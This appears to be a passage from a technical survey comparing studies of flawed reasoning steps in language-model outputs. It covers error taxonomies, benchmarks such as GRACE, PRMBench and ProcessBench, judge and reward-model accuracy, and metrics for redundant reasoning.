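| Groundedness violation | Wikipedia | Makes a claim that no document supports | A film director died in Rome, because a passage mentions an embassy there |
| Contradiction | Wikipedia | Opposes an explicit statement | The Russians won at Borodino, though the passage says the French did |
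| Confusion | Wikipedia | Attaches a fact to the wrong thing | Finland uses the Dutch word for a type of college |
| Evidence neglect | Wikipedia | Says that information is missing when it is there | No passage dates the Circus Maximus, though one does |

Pham and colleagues derived these categories from the errors themselves rather than from a preset list. They asked a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to describe in its own words anything wrong in a sample of steps, and it flagged over 30,000. A clustering program then sorted the descriptions into 138 groups by similarity, leaving 14% of the descriptions ungrouped, and the researchers merged the groups by hand.

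This worked better for the Wikipedia questions than for the exams. Descriptions of logical errors tended to be vague ("the conclusion does not follow"), so the program put nearly all of them into one cluster of 10,700 steps. The researchers reran the process on the exam errors with a prompt about logical structure. That gave 53 smaller clusters, which they merged into four categories.

They also repeated the process with a different model, Gemma-4-31B, and arrived at the same eight categories. This is some evidence that the list isn't specific to one model, although people again did the merging and some of their choices look strained. For example, they put a cluster called "False Negative Context Claim" under wrong argument reading, though its name sounds more like evidence neglect. In a separate check, when they matched Gemma's descriptions of the original steps to the original clusters,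 the share of exam errors in the reversed reasoning category fell from 25.7% to 13.3%. The categories seem usable as labels, but their frequencies depend a good deal on which model does the labelling.

Three language models then judged every step. Pham and colleagues took training data from traces on which the judges largely agreed. For the test set, they chose traces on which the judges disagreed, to keep it difficult. It contains 437 traces and 2,044 steps. Four people with bachelor's degrees, working in pairs, labelled these, and a fifth, more experienced annotator settled their disagreements.

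The annotators reached a Cohen's κ (kappa) of 0.82 on whether a step was faithful and 0.75 on the category of error. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both annotators randomly marked 40% of steps as unfaithful, they would agree on 52% of steps. At that rate, a κ of 0.82 corresponds to raw agreement on about 91% of steps.

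The fairer comparison for this figure is with the physics pilot's 86% agreement on whether a trace contained any error, rather than its much lower 43%, which came from a very different task. The physics annotators had to pick one step out of about ten, and check graduate-level derivations to do it. The GRACE annotators gave each step a yes-or-no label, in traces of about four or five steps, with the documents beside them.

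In the test set, unfaithful steps made up 44% and 49% of steps in the two Wikipedia sets and about 30% in each of the exam sets. Open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters averaged 24% unfaithful steps, and those with 7 to 14 billion averaged 44%. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 58%.

Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. As in the physics study, the model corrected its error in some of these. In one, it first accepted that a man who sold a bicycle with defective brakes had committed fraud, then noticed that the passage never says he knew about the brakes and chose the right option. The 49.5% includes both cases like this and cases where the answer had no support.

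### Averaging the marks of small models

The highest published rates of right answers resting on flawed steps come from *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, January 2026). Advani tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K, on school science questions from ARC, and on HotpotQA, which requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Model judges scored each step 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. A trace's Reasoning Integrity Score is the average of its step scores, and traces scoring below 0.8 count as "flawed".

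By this measure, the reasoning was flawed in 50% of Mistral's right answers, 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's. Rates on individual tasks ranged from 44% (Mistral on GSM8K) to 84% (Qwen on HotpotQA).

With an average, unlike a rule about the first false step, the effect of a wrong step depends on the length of the trace. A four-step trace with one wrong step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step trace with one wrong step scores exactly 0.8 and passes. The pens trace would pass if the law about dozens were its only fault, and a ten-step trace could pass with two wrong steps. A two-step trace fails if one of its steps gets a half mark.

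Advani suggests that Qwen had the highest rate because its longer reasoning gave it more opportunities for error. That would make sense if a single error were enough to fail a trace, but traces are judged by their average score, which extra sound steps also raise. If a model's steps typically score above 0.8, writing more of them should make a low average less likely.

A bigger problem is that the main text and the appendix describe different procedures. The main text lists GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judges, with a majority vote deciding each mark, while the appendix lists DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The prompt in the appendix allows only "yes" or "no" on whether the context "fully and correctly" supports a step, so it couldn't have produced half marks. The two parts also give different levels of randomness for generating the traces.

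If the yes-or-no prompt produced the scores, they measure something close to context faithfulness, and a model would lose marks for correctly recalling a fact from memory. That would help explain the very high rates on HotpotQA. It would also cast doubt on the study's finding that scores improved when the model received the relevant context before answering, because steps that follow a given text are more likely to have support in it.

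The model judges agreed with one another fairly well, with a κ of 0.657 on 500 steps, but the study did not compare their marks with human ones. If they were all too strict in the same way, κ would still be high.

Small models make mistakes in their working. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, asked Llama-3-8B to work out 3x, 2y and then 3x + 2y for numbers up to 100,000, and it got the last step right only 42% of the time. But most such mistakes lead to a wrong answer, so we can't use them to estimate how often right answers have flawed reasoning.

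### Which figures can be compared

The main figures answer two different questions:

| Study | Models and task | Who labelled | What makes a trace flawed | Flawed among right answers | Right among flawed traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Twelve open models, mathematics | People | Any error, including a missing justification | 3.5% (GSM8K), 18.8% (MATH), 32.2% (OlympiadBench), 51.8% (Omni-MATH) | Depends on the sampling |
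| Yeadon and colleagues | Three frontier models, hard physics | People and models, with rulings by the lead author | Any false step | 15.6% | 22.4% |
| Pham and colleagues | Ten models, questions about documents | People | Any step without support in the documents | – | 49.5% |
| Advani | Three small models, mathematics and general questions | Models | Average mark below 0.8 | 50–69%, by model | – |

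Both percentages for the physics study count the same 24 traces, which reach a right answer despite an error. These are 15.6% of the 154 traces with right answers, the kind of rate that Uesato and colleagues call trace error, and 22.4% of the 107 traces with an error. The GRACE figure of 49.5% is comparable to the 22.4%, but not to the 15.6% or to Advani's 50–69%.

The share of flawed solutions that reach the right answer also depends heavily on how many wrong answers are in the sample. Zheng and colleagues chose 500 solutions with right answers and 500 with wrong answers from Omni-MATH. They found errors in 259 of the solutions with right answers and in all of those with wrong answers, so 34% of the flawed solutions had the right answer. If they had chosen 100 with right answers and 900 with wrong answers, the figure would have been about 5%, even though the models reasoned the same way.

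Even the 22.4% and the 49.5% are hard to compare. Pham and colleagues chose traces on which their model judges disagreed, and these may contain more borderline faults than ordinary traces. Their exam questions are also multiple choice, so a model with bad reasoning can still guess the right option. The 49.5% describes their test set but isn't an estimate of how often models in general reach a right answer despite an unfaithful step.

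Like Zheng and colleagues, Advani measures flawed reasoning as a share of right answers, and both studies include GSM8K. Zheng and colleagues found an error in 7 of 200 right answers, while Advani reports flawed reasoning in 44% to 63%, depending on the model. Some of the models in the earlier study were larger, but Zheng and colleagues saw no model with a notably higher rate than the others. Their rule was also stricter in one respect, since a single error was enough to count an answer as flawed. The gap is most likely due to Advani's judges marking down many steps that a mathematician would accept. Until someone checks those marks by hand, the 50–69% shouldn't be taken as the rate at which small models are right for the wrong reasons.

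Better models don't always have lower rates of flawed reasoning behind right answers. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that, on AIME competition problems, general models reached right answers through flawed reasoning significantly more often than models specialised in mathematics. Drawing more samples from a model didn't remove the gap between its automatically marked and hand-marked accuracy. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of over 5,000 model-written proofs with human grades, reports that requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered the accuracy of two strong models by very different amounts, 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost 30% for o3.

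Comparisons are safest within a single study, where the annotation rule stays the same. The rise from 3.5% to 51.8% in Zheng and colleagues' study is good evidence that right answers rest on flawed steps more often when problems are harder. The rates of unfaithful steps in GRACE allow a rough comparison of models on the same kind of question.

The mathematics and physics figures are the most comparable across studies. Both give the share of right answers whose reasoning contains at least one error. But Zheng and colleagues also counted missing justifications as errors, so a trace that jumps to a correct formula without deriving it could count as flawed in their study but not in the physics one. The studies also differ in subject and question difficulty. The lower rate in the newer study may partly reflect better models, but these two studies can't show how much.

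## Benchmark tests of judges and reward models

Expert annotation is slow, so researchers who need labels for thousands of traces usually get them from another model. Some use a model judge, a general language model that is given the question, the trace and a definition of an error, and writes out a verdict. In their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues asked each judge for three things: whether the trace contained an error, the number of the first step with an error, and a confidence rating. Others use a process reward model. Most of these produce only a score between 0 and 1 at a marker after each step, and a threshold turns each score into "correct" or "incorrect".

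### Scoring the labels

Suppose the true labels for the pens trace mark steps 2 and 3 as wrong and the other three as sound, and a judge flags steps 3 and 5. Its score depends on the measure:

- Step F1 combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong steps that the judge flags). Both are 1/2 here, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.5.
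- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall, also known as sensitivity, and specificity, which is the share of sound steps the judge leaves alone. Here it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. Flagging everything or flagging nothing gives 0.5.
- First-error accuracy asks only whether the judge named the earliest wrong step. This judge named step 3 instead of step 2, so it gets no credit.

ProcessBench, the collection that Zheng and colleagues annotated, defines "F1" differently, combining the share of flawed solutions in which a model finds the first error with the share of error-free solutions it accepts.

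An ordinary F1 also depends on whether it measures how well a model detects wrong steps or right ones. In PRMBench, the test that Song and colleagues built, about 16% of the steps contain a planted fault, so a model that accepted every step would get an F1 of about 0.91 for correct steps and zero for wrong ones. Song and colleagues therefore report PRMScore, a weighted sum of the two F1 scores, on which random guessing gets 50 out of 100.

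### Tests with planted errors

Planted errors take little work to label because whoever inserts an error knows where it is. GPT-4o made PRMBench this way from correct solutions. The benchmark has 6,216 items with an average of 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong. A filter removed badly structured outputs, and five volunteers checked a tenth of the items. They accepted just over 92% of the changes as plausible and as examples of the intended error. If the rest are similar, as many as 500 items may have doubtful labels.

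Some of the scores from early 2025 were:

| Scorer | Overall | Redundant steps | Circular logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.8 | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.8 | 68.5 | 63.8 |
| o1-mini (394 items only) | 68.8 | 65.6 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 50.4 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 57.0 | 62.4 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 50.1 |
| Average of 14 open process reward models | 57.7 | 50.5 | 52.9 |

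The open reward models were no better than chance at finding redundant steps, partly because PRMBench counts true but unnecessary steps, such as "36 is an even number", as faults. A model trained to separate true steps from false ones would not be expected to reject them. ReasonEval-7B, whose training included a label for correct steps that make no progress, did best among the open reward models on redundancy despite a middling overall score.

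*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* tests newer models, though mostly small, cheap ones: GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each judged 200 items from each of PRMBench's three groups of categories. They still did worse on redundancy, finding the first faulty step in 50% to 72% of the items with redundant or circular steps, compared with 71% to 77% of those with false or contradictory steps.

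On the redundant and circular items in that study, the four models labelled 67% to 77% of steps correctly, which is worse than if they had accepted every step. That would score about 81%, based on the average numbers of steps and faults in those categories. The reported F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.86 appear to be for correct steps, in which case they are also lower than the score of about 0.90 from accepting every step.

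Li and colleagues inserted their six types of hallucination in two stages. Llama-3-70B first decided whether a step in a correct solution could contain a given type of error. A factual inconsistency, for instance, needs a step that mentions an object or a named entity. The model then received the problem, the correct steps so far and two worked examples, and wrote a next step containing the error. Li and colleagues used 800 solutions from each of two mathematics collections and produced 12,000 examples per collection, split evenly among the six types.

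FG-PRM is a set of detectors, each trained separately on one type of error. On planted errors, it beat GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku at finding context, logical and instruction inconsistencies and calculation errors. The two general models did better on factual inconsistencies and fabrications, probably because they had more factual knowledge. GPT-3.5 had the best average F1, at 0.513. Both comparison models were small or old even in 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current judges.

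### How closely planted errors resemble real ones

In one of Song and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o seems to have copied part of its instructions for planting the error into the text. The example is the cosine product from the earlier discussion of hard cases, in which the solver tries a formula for sums, gives up and states the right answer. The last step is "Therefore, the mistake didn't change the value of x", but no earlier step called anything a mistake. The official label for this last step is "correct", but both GPT-4o and Gemini gave it the lowest possible score when they acted as judges.

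The mix of errors is artificial too. PRMBench has about 750 items for each kind of error, but models don't make all kinds equally often. In the part of GRACE based on Wikipedia passages, for example, claims that no document supports made up 46% of the unfaithful steps. An overall PRMBench score therefore averages over a mix of errors that probably no model would produce by itself.

Li and colleagues also tested their detectors on real errors. Five researchers labelled ChatGPT's solutions to mathematics problems and collected 50 examples of each type of hallucination. The detector for context inconsistencies scored 0.526 on these and 0.488 on planted errors, while an ordinary process reward model scored 0.394 and 0.399. The advantage of specialised training therefore held for real errors, at least of this type. But every solution in the human-labelled set contained the error being tested for.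 Most types are rare in ordinary traces, so a detector would have more chances to raise false alarms, and its precision would probably be lower.

In an example that Li and colleagues present as a success, FG-PRM caught one error but missed an earlier one. The task is to find the surface area of a box with sides of 5, 7 and 11. In step 6 the solver calculates 2 × 5 × 7 as 74 instead of 70 and gets a total of 338. Step 7 contains another mistake, and step 8 gives the correct area, 334. FG-PRM flagged step 7, which a detector without error types had accepted, but it accepted the multiplication error in step 6 with a score of 0.87.

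A reward model that is good at finding planted errors may not be good at other tasks. Song and colleagues had seven reward models each choose the best of eight answers to competition problems. The models' success rates were almost unrelated to their PRMScores (rank correlation −0.05). This is weak evidence, though, because the success rates were all within 2.4 percentage points of one another, and differences that small could be mostly noise.

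Planted errors are useful for testing whether a detector recognises a particular kind of fault, since natural examples of rare faults are hard to collect. But they are a poor basis for estimating how many real errors the detector would catch.

### Natural errors in answers based on documents

Pham and colleagues tested detectors on GRACE, which contains errors that models made themselves. They gave each detector the documents, the question, the full trace and definitions of the error categories. The detector had to classify each step as faithful or assign it an error category.

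| Detector | Finding unfaithful steps (F1) | Naming the error type (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning | 68.6 | 64.8 |

Small models improved a great deal with training. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 6,915 other traces, and its F1 score for finding unfaithful steps rose from 49.6 to 71.2. But the starting score was very low. If F1 counts unfaithful steps as the positive class, a detector that flagged every step would average about 55 across the four sets of questions. Three larger models, not people, labeled the training data, so the 8B model was learning to imitate those judges.

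The ranking may be biased because the test traces are ones on which the researchers' three model judges disagreed. When judges disagree about whether a step is faithful, at least one must be wrong, so this selection puts those judges, which included Qwen3.5-27B and a Gemma 4 model, at a disadvantage. The 4-point gap between Gemma and Gemini might be smaller on ordinary traces.

The prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. Removing the error categories from the prompt lowered F1 for finding unfaithful steps from 77.5 to 68.8 for Gemma and from 74.6 to 68.7 for Qwen3.5-27B. Labelling one step at a time, without seeing later steps, reduced Gemma's score to 67.3 but raised Qwen's slightly. A published score therefore reflects both the model and its prompt, and a small difference between two judges may come from the prompt alone.

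### Judges that know the answer

The detectors in GRACE didn't receive the correct answer, though many evaluations supply it because labelled questions normally come with one. To test the effect of supplying it, Yeadon and colleagues had eight models judge the 237 physics traces under several conditions. In one, the judge received only the problem and the trace. In another, it also received a reference answer, which the prompt described as known to be correct, and a warning that a right answer doesn't imply sound reasoning.

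| Average over eight judges | Without the answer | With a trusted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Sensitivity (flawed traces flagged) | 0.619 | 0.836 |
| Specificity (clean traces passed) | 0.655 | 0.757 |
| Exact first false step found | 0.261 | 0.379 |

When judges were shown an unverified answer and told not to trust it, their balanced accuracy averaged 0.712. Individual judges varied widely. Without the answer, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.844, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.795 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.525. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a recall of 0.972, which would have ranked first if false alarms were ignored, but its balanced accuracy was low because it flagged nearly everything.

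Most of the improvement came from comparing final answers. When a trace ended in a wrong answer, the trusted answer raised recall by 0.299. Among the 24 traces that reached the right answer despite an error, recall changed by −0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030). The interval includes zero, so there is no evidence that the trusted answer helped on these traces and no firm evidence that it did harm. Across all traces with right answers, with or without errors, balanced accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.586 to 0.597.

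The higher score requires little reasoning. A program that never reads the steps and flags a trace whenever its final answer differs from the reference would catch the 83 flawed traces with wrong answers, miss the 24 flawed traces with right answers, and raise no false alarms on the 130 clean ones. Its balanced accuracy would be (83/107 + 130/130) / 2 = 0.888, well above the judges' average.

Traces with right and wrong answers may also differ in other ways, which weakens the comparison between them. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with seven of the judges, keeping each trace the same and changing only the "known correct" answer. When the researchers supplied a trace's own wrong answer as the reference, judges flagged the trace much less often than when they had the true answer (a drop of 0.659), and less often than when they had no answer (a drop of 0.389).

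The false reference answer even led judges to pass traces whose errors they had found without it. In the 177 cases where a judge without an answer had identified the exact step with the error, it passed the trace 55.4% of the time when given the false answer, compared with 1.1% when given the true one. The better judges were no less susceptible. Gemini 3.1 Pro's flag rate fell from 0.841 without an answer to 0.268 with the false one, and Claude Fable 5's fell from 0.833 to 0.192.

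Conversely, giving judges a wrong reference answer for a clean trace raised flagging by 0.580. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the trace rather than the conclusion, reporting a nonexistent error that would account for the mismatch with the reference answer.

A benchmark that gives the judge the correct answer tests answer-checking and step-checking together, so its score will overstate how well the judge evaluates reasoning. The problem is worst for flawed traces with right answers, which outcome rewards also miss. It is still reasonable for a judge to rely on an answer that the prompt calls correct, and a reliable reference is useful if the aim is to catch as many bad traces as possible. But references can also be wrong by accident, as with the 16 physics questions whose official answers were faulty. Yeadon and colleagues recommend testing judges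 without the answer, reporting results separately for right-answer and wrong-answer traces, and checking whether the judge flags the right step.

On PRMBench, *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* found that supplying the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the one significant difference was tiny. This is compatible with the previous finding, despite the apparent difference, because the study scored individual steps, and knowing the answer gives little help in finding the wrong step. Many planted faults, such as redundant steps, also leave the final answer unchanged. The paper concludes that uncertainty about the answer doesn't cause flawed reasoning, but its PRMBench test can't show that, because the models were checking someone else's steps and not writing their own.

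### Why reward models accept plausible wrong steps

Many process reward models accept too many wrong steps. On PRMBench, ReasonEval-7B correctly labelled 95.5% of correct steps but only 21.2% of wrong ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bias in Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which accepted 95% of correct steps and 69% of wrong ones. The bias isn't universal, since GenPRM-7B rejected 74% of wrong steps but also 48% of correct ones.

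Agrawal and colleagues trace the problem to the training data and how models learn from it. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of complete solutions are, because a long solution can go well for many steps before its first mistake. Standard training classifies each step separately as correct or incorrect, so a model trained on this data can do fairly well by labeling any step that reads like normal mathematics as correct.

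Their method, PRISM, trains the model on comparisons instead. Each example has one beginning of a solution and two possible next steps, one right and one wrong. The loss is:

loss = −log σ(score of the right step − score of the wrong step)

Here σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose that after "3 × 12 = 36", the model scores "36 + 4 = 40" at 0.85 and "36 is a multiple of 12, so no pens are loose" at 0.80. Standard training would push the second score towards zero regardless of the first. PRISM only trains the model to widen the gap between them.

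PRM800K provided about 26,000 such pairs. Agrawal and colleagues raised the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. They trained on easy pairs first, then on pairs with closer scores, and left out those that the model ranked in the wrong order.

On PRMBench, the share of wrong steps that the Qwen model accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%. The share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%, and PRMScore went from 65.5 to 68.0. Standard training on the enlarged data left the model accepting 67.0% of wrong steps, so the comparisons mattered more than the extra examples. The paired data contain as many wrong steps as right ones, but balancing the labels this way did little without a change in training method. The imbalance may still have shaped the model in its original training.

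PRISM makes more mistakes in total than the original model. In 1,000 PRMBench steps, about 157 are wrong and 843 are right. The original model would accept 109 of the wrong steps and reject 36 of the right ones, for 145 mistakes. PRISM would accept 74 and reject 107, for 181. Whether PRISM is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong step than to reject a right one.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting wrong work costs more. Suppose a system samples many answers and picks one that the reward model accepts. If a fraction p of answers are right, and the model accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *b* of right ones, the chance of picking a right answer approaches:

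p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

With *a* = 0, this chance equals 1 for any *b* below 1, so rejecting some good answers only means drawing more samples. If *a* is above zero, the chance stays below 1 however many samples the system draws, even with *b* = 0. Real reward models make both kinds of mistake, so *b* also lowers the limit. If half the answers are right and we apply the step-level error rates to whole answers, the limit is 58% for the original model and 65% for PRISM. The trade is therefore worthwhile in this setting, but the gain is smaller than the fall in accepted errors might suggest.

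PRISM brought no overall gain on the natural errors in ProcessBench. It made the model stricter but not much better at telling right steps from wrong ones. In the MATH portion, the model found the first error in 72.6% of flawed solutions, up from 67.0%, but accepted only 82.0% of sound ones, down from 91.1%. F1 on MATH went from 77.2 to 77.0. F1 rose slightly on the easiest set and fell by one to two points on the two hardest.

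The extra training pairs may explain some of that strictness. PRISM treats a later step from a good solution as a bad next step because it comes too early, even though it is usually true. An example would be opening a trace with "36 + 4 = 40" before multiplying anything. This could teach a model to spot unjustified leaps, but also to penalise a solver who sensibly skips a line. The biggest gain on PRMBench was in circular logic, from 55.0 to 66.0 by the end of training, while the score for plain redundancy rose only from 49.1 to 53.5.

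### Errors that appear, persist and get repaired

Most process reward models have no explicit way to represent a correction. The human labels in PRM800K stop at the first error, so a model trained on them sees few examples of what happens afterwards. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, instead estimate whether the reasoning is in a valid state after each step. "Valid" means that the argument the trace currently relies on has no unresolved error. For each step, their model predicts two probabilities:

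- the break probability, α, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning
- the repair probability, β, that the step resolves or replaces an earlier error

If p is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the new probability is:

p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

The starting value is 1, since no reasoning has yet gone wrong. Here is the self-correcting pens trace from earlier, with invented probabilities:

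| Step | Break (α) | Repair (β) | Probability of being valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 35 | 0.90 | – | 0.10 |
| Wait, it's 36 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 36 + 4 = 40 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

The trace ends with a high score, but ReasonEval's minimum rule would fail it because of its first step. If the repair probability were always zero, the final value would be 0.09. The first error can still be identified, because it is the first step where the probability falls below 0.5.

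This structure lets Gan and colleagues train on both step labels, from a fifth of PRM800K, and a larger set of solutions labelled only as right or wrong. A right-or-wrong label applies to the final state, and training passes the signal back through the chain of probabilities to earlier steps. A flawed trace with a right answer can therefore mislead the model. For example, the trace whose errors cancel (35 + 5 = 40) would count as ending in a valid state, which would push the model to infer a correction that never happened. Gan and colleagues used data that another reward model had already filtered for doubtful cases, which should reduce the problem but can't remove it.

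Gan and colleagues' model averaged an F1 of 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.6 for a conventional reward model trained on step labels alone. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had far more step labels, averaged 70.5. Gan and colleagues report that their model beat Qwen's on the MATH portion by 71.5 to 67.3. But Agrawal and colleagues measured 77.2 for the same Qwen model on that portion, while the two papers' scores for it on the other three portions differ by at most 0.1. The 67.3 may be an error, in which case Qwen's model is ahead on all four portions.

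The repair probability contributed little to these scores. Setting it to zero reduced the ProcessBench average by 1.3 points, while stopping the right-or-wrong labels from influencing earlier steps reduced it by 4.0. ProcessBench isn't a good test of repair, because it only tests whether a model finds the first error. For a more direct test, Gan and colleagues used another language model to label about 10,000 pairs of neighbouring steps. Repair scores were generally higher where that model labelled a recovery, but no person checked its labels.

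The trained model also carries less forward from step to step than the idea suggests. Under the formula, a change in the earlier probability is multiplied by 1 − α − β in the next one. This factor is 0.87 in the last row of the pens example, but its median in the trained model was 0.09. At a typical step, the model's estimate therefore depends mostly on a fresh assessment of the reasoning and only a little on whether the reasoning was valid one step earlier.

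## Text measures and cutting experiments on redundancy

The detectors in the previous section were weakest on redundant steps, partly because a redundant step can be true. ReasonEval's redundancy score depends on a trained model's rating of whether a step makes progress. Other researchers measure redundancy more directly. Some search the text for repetition or for material after the answer, and others cut the trace and test whether the model can still answer.

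### Repeated conclusions

The simplest text measure counts shared words. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Informativeness Search for Effective and Efficient LLM Reasoning*, treat each line as a step and pick out its conclusion by looking for commas and words such as "so" and "thus". They then compare conclusions by their three-word sequences:

novelty = 1 − the highest overlap with any earlier conclusion

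Wang and colleagues count a step as redundant if its conclusion overlaps with that of an earlier step by more than 70%. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, repeated itself most on deductive puzzles, where the premises often use similar words. They also had the model write several candidates for each step and discarded those with low novelty. Accuracy on one set of puzzles rose from 41.2% to 45.1%, but that is only 8 more correct answers out of 204, so it is weak evidence that repetition causes mistakes as well as wasting tokens.

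Word overlap can easily misclassify steps. "The total number of pens is now 36" and "The total number of pens is now 40" share five of their six three-word sequences, so the second would count as redundant even though it gives the answer. The check in the pens trace, "12 + 12 + 12 = 36", shares only "12 = 36" with "3 × 12 = 36", so it would count as new even though it repeats that calculation.

General-purpose embeddings don't always identify redundant steps correctly. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that two steps can be about the same thing even though the second makes progress, and that two differently worded steps can repeat the same check. They trained an embedding model to tell new steps from repeated ones.

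### Before and after the first correct answer

Zhen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Overthinking*, split each trace at the first sentence that states the correct answer. Everything after that sentence is external redundancy:

external redundancy = 1 − (tokens up to the end of that sentence / all tokens)

If a 1,000-token trace first gives the correct answer at token 600, its external redundancy is 40%. Zhen and colleagues measured external redundancy in two small Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's traces. The 7-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill-7B, averaged 36% on GSM8K, 52% on MATH-500 (a 500-problem sample of MATH) and 31% on the 2024 AIME. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 43%, 55% and 29%.

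Internal redundancy covers the part of the trace up to the first correct answer. A window slides over the sentences, and the score compares the embeddings of successive windows:

internal redundancy = the average cosine similarity between neighbouring windows

A high score means the text changes slowly. On samples of 20 problems from each of three collections, DeepSeek-R1's windows were more alike than those in human solutions or GPT-4o's answers.

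The two small models' scores of 0.70 to 0.78 don't measure the share of their reasoning that was wasted. The window moves by half its length at each step, so neighbouring windows share about half their sentences, and even an efficient trace would score well above zero. Human reference solutions are also edited write-ups, not records of someone working the problem out. Zhen and colleagues treat the score as a relative measure, since a coherent argument needs some similarity between neighbouring passages. They add that it can miss repeated reasoning that is worded differently.

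When Zhen and colleagues trained models to reduce each kind of redundancy, removing text after the answer had little effect on accuracy, but reducing internal redundancy too much lowered accuracy.

External redundancy is undefined for a trace in which the correct answer never appears. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, therefore start counting where a trace's own final answer first appears, whether or not it is right. Across six mathematics collections, the text after that point made up 39.8% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces when its answer was right and 42.5% when it was wrong.

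This extra text rarely changed the answer. On MATH-500, the first complete answer in a trace matched the final one 95.8% of the time, and in the rest the answer changed for better or worse. Chang and colleagues distinguish checks on intermediate results, which can stop an error from spreading, from repeated checks on a finished answer, which make up most of the text after the first answer.

### CoTJudger's graph of steps

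Text after the answer is fairly easy to find, but a detour before it is not. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, look for detours by turning the trace into a graph:

1. GPT-5 divides the trace into steps and labels what each one does, such as drawing an inference, checking a result, correcting an error or trying another approach.
2. GPT-5 finds every step that states a final answer, and the system checks whether the answer is right.
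3. The system links each step to the next. It then adds shortcuts that bypass checks that confirmed an earlier step, errors that the model later corrected and approaches that it replaced.
4. The system lists the routes from the start to a correct answer, shortest first. GPT-5 reads each route and judges whether the answer follows from those steps alone. The first route that passes is the "shortest effective path".

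The redundancy ratio is:

redundancy = (steps in the trace − steps on the path) / steps in the trace

The short pens trace is "3 × 12 = 36. Check: 12 + 12 + 12 = 36. 36 + 4 = 40." A shortcut skips the check, so the path includes only two of the three steps and the redundancy is 33%.

Li, Shi and colleagues ran 21 models on 896 questions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Average redundancy ranged from 33% for Gemini 3 Pro to 87% for Qwen3-Max. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 78%, with about 150 steps per trace, 12 of them on the path. The average path had between 7 and 13 steps for every model except Qwen3-Max, which averaged 47. The models therefore differed much more in the number of steps off the path than in the number on it.

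The low figures for the Gemini models may be misleading. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4,160 tokens but only 11 steps, or about 390 tokens per step, compared with 29 tokens per step for DeepSeek-R1. The steps probably came from a summary of the model's reasoning and the token count from the full version. A summary would have left out much of the repetition.

A more basic limitation is that CoTJudger's graph treats every check that confirms a result as skippable, so the method can't show whether such a check was worth making. The ratio is best read as the share of the trace that a finished write-up could leave out.

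Li, Shi and colleagues tested whether the paths keep the essential reasoning. They had GPT-5 rewrite the paths with the final answer hidden, then gave the rewritten paths to the models that had produced the traces. The models kept the original answer 95.1% of the time. This is encouraging, but the models may have reached some of those answers by solving the problems again.

### Stopping the model early

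Text measures judge what a trace contains. Truncation instead tests how much of the trace the model needs before it can answer. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, give a model the question and the first k steps of its own trace. They then add the marker that ends its reasoning and the opening words of a final answer. They repeat this for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and call the first k that produces the right answer k*. For a trace with N steps:

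redundancy = 1 − k*/N

If a trace has 20 steps and the model can first answer correctly after step 4, then k* = 4 and the redundancy is 80%.

The model has at most 64 tokens for its forced answer, which leaves little room for more reasoning. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that some models continue reasoning in the answer section when they are cut off very early, so without a limit, the cut would move their reasoning instead of removing it.

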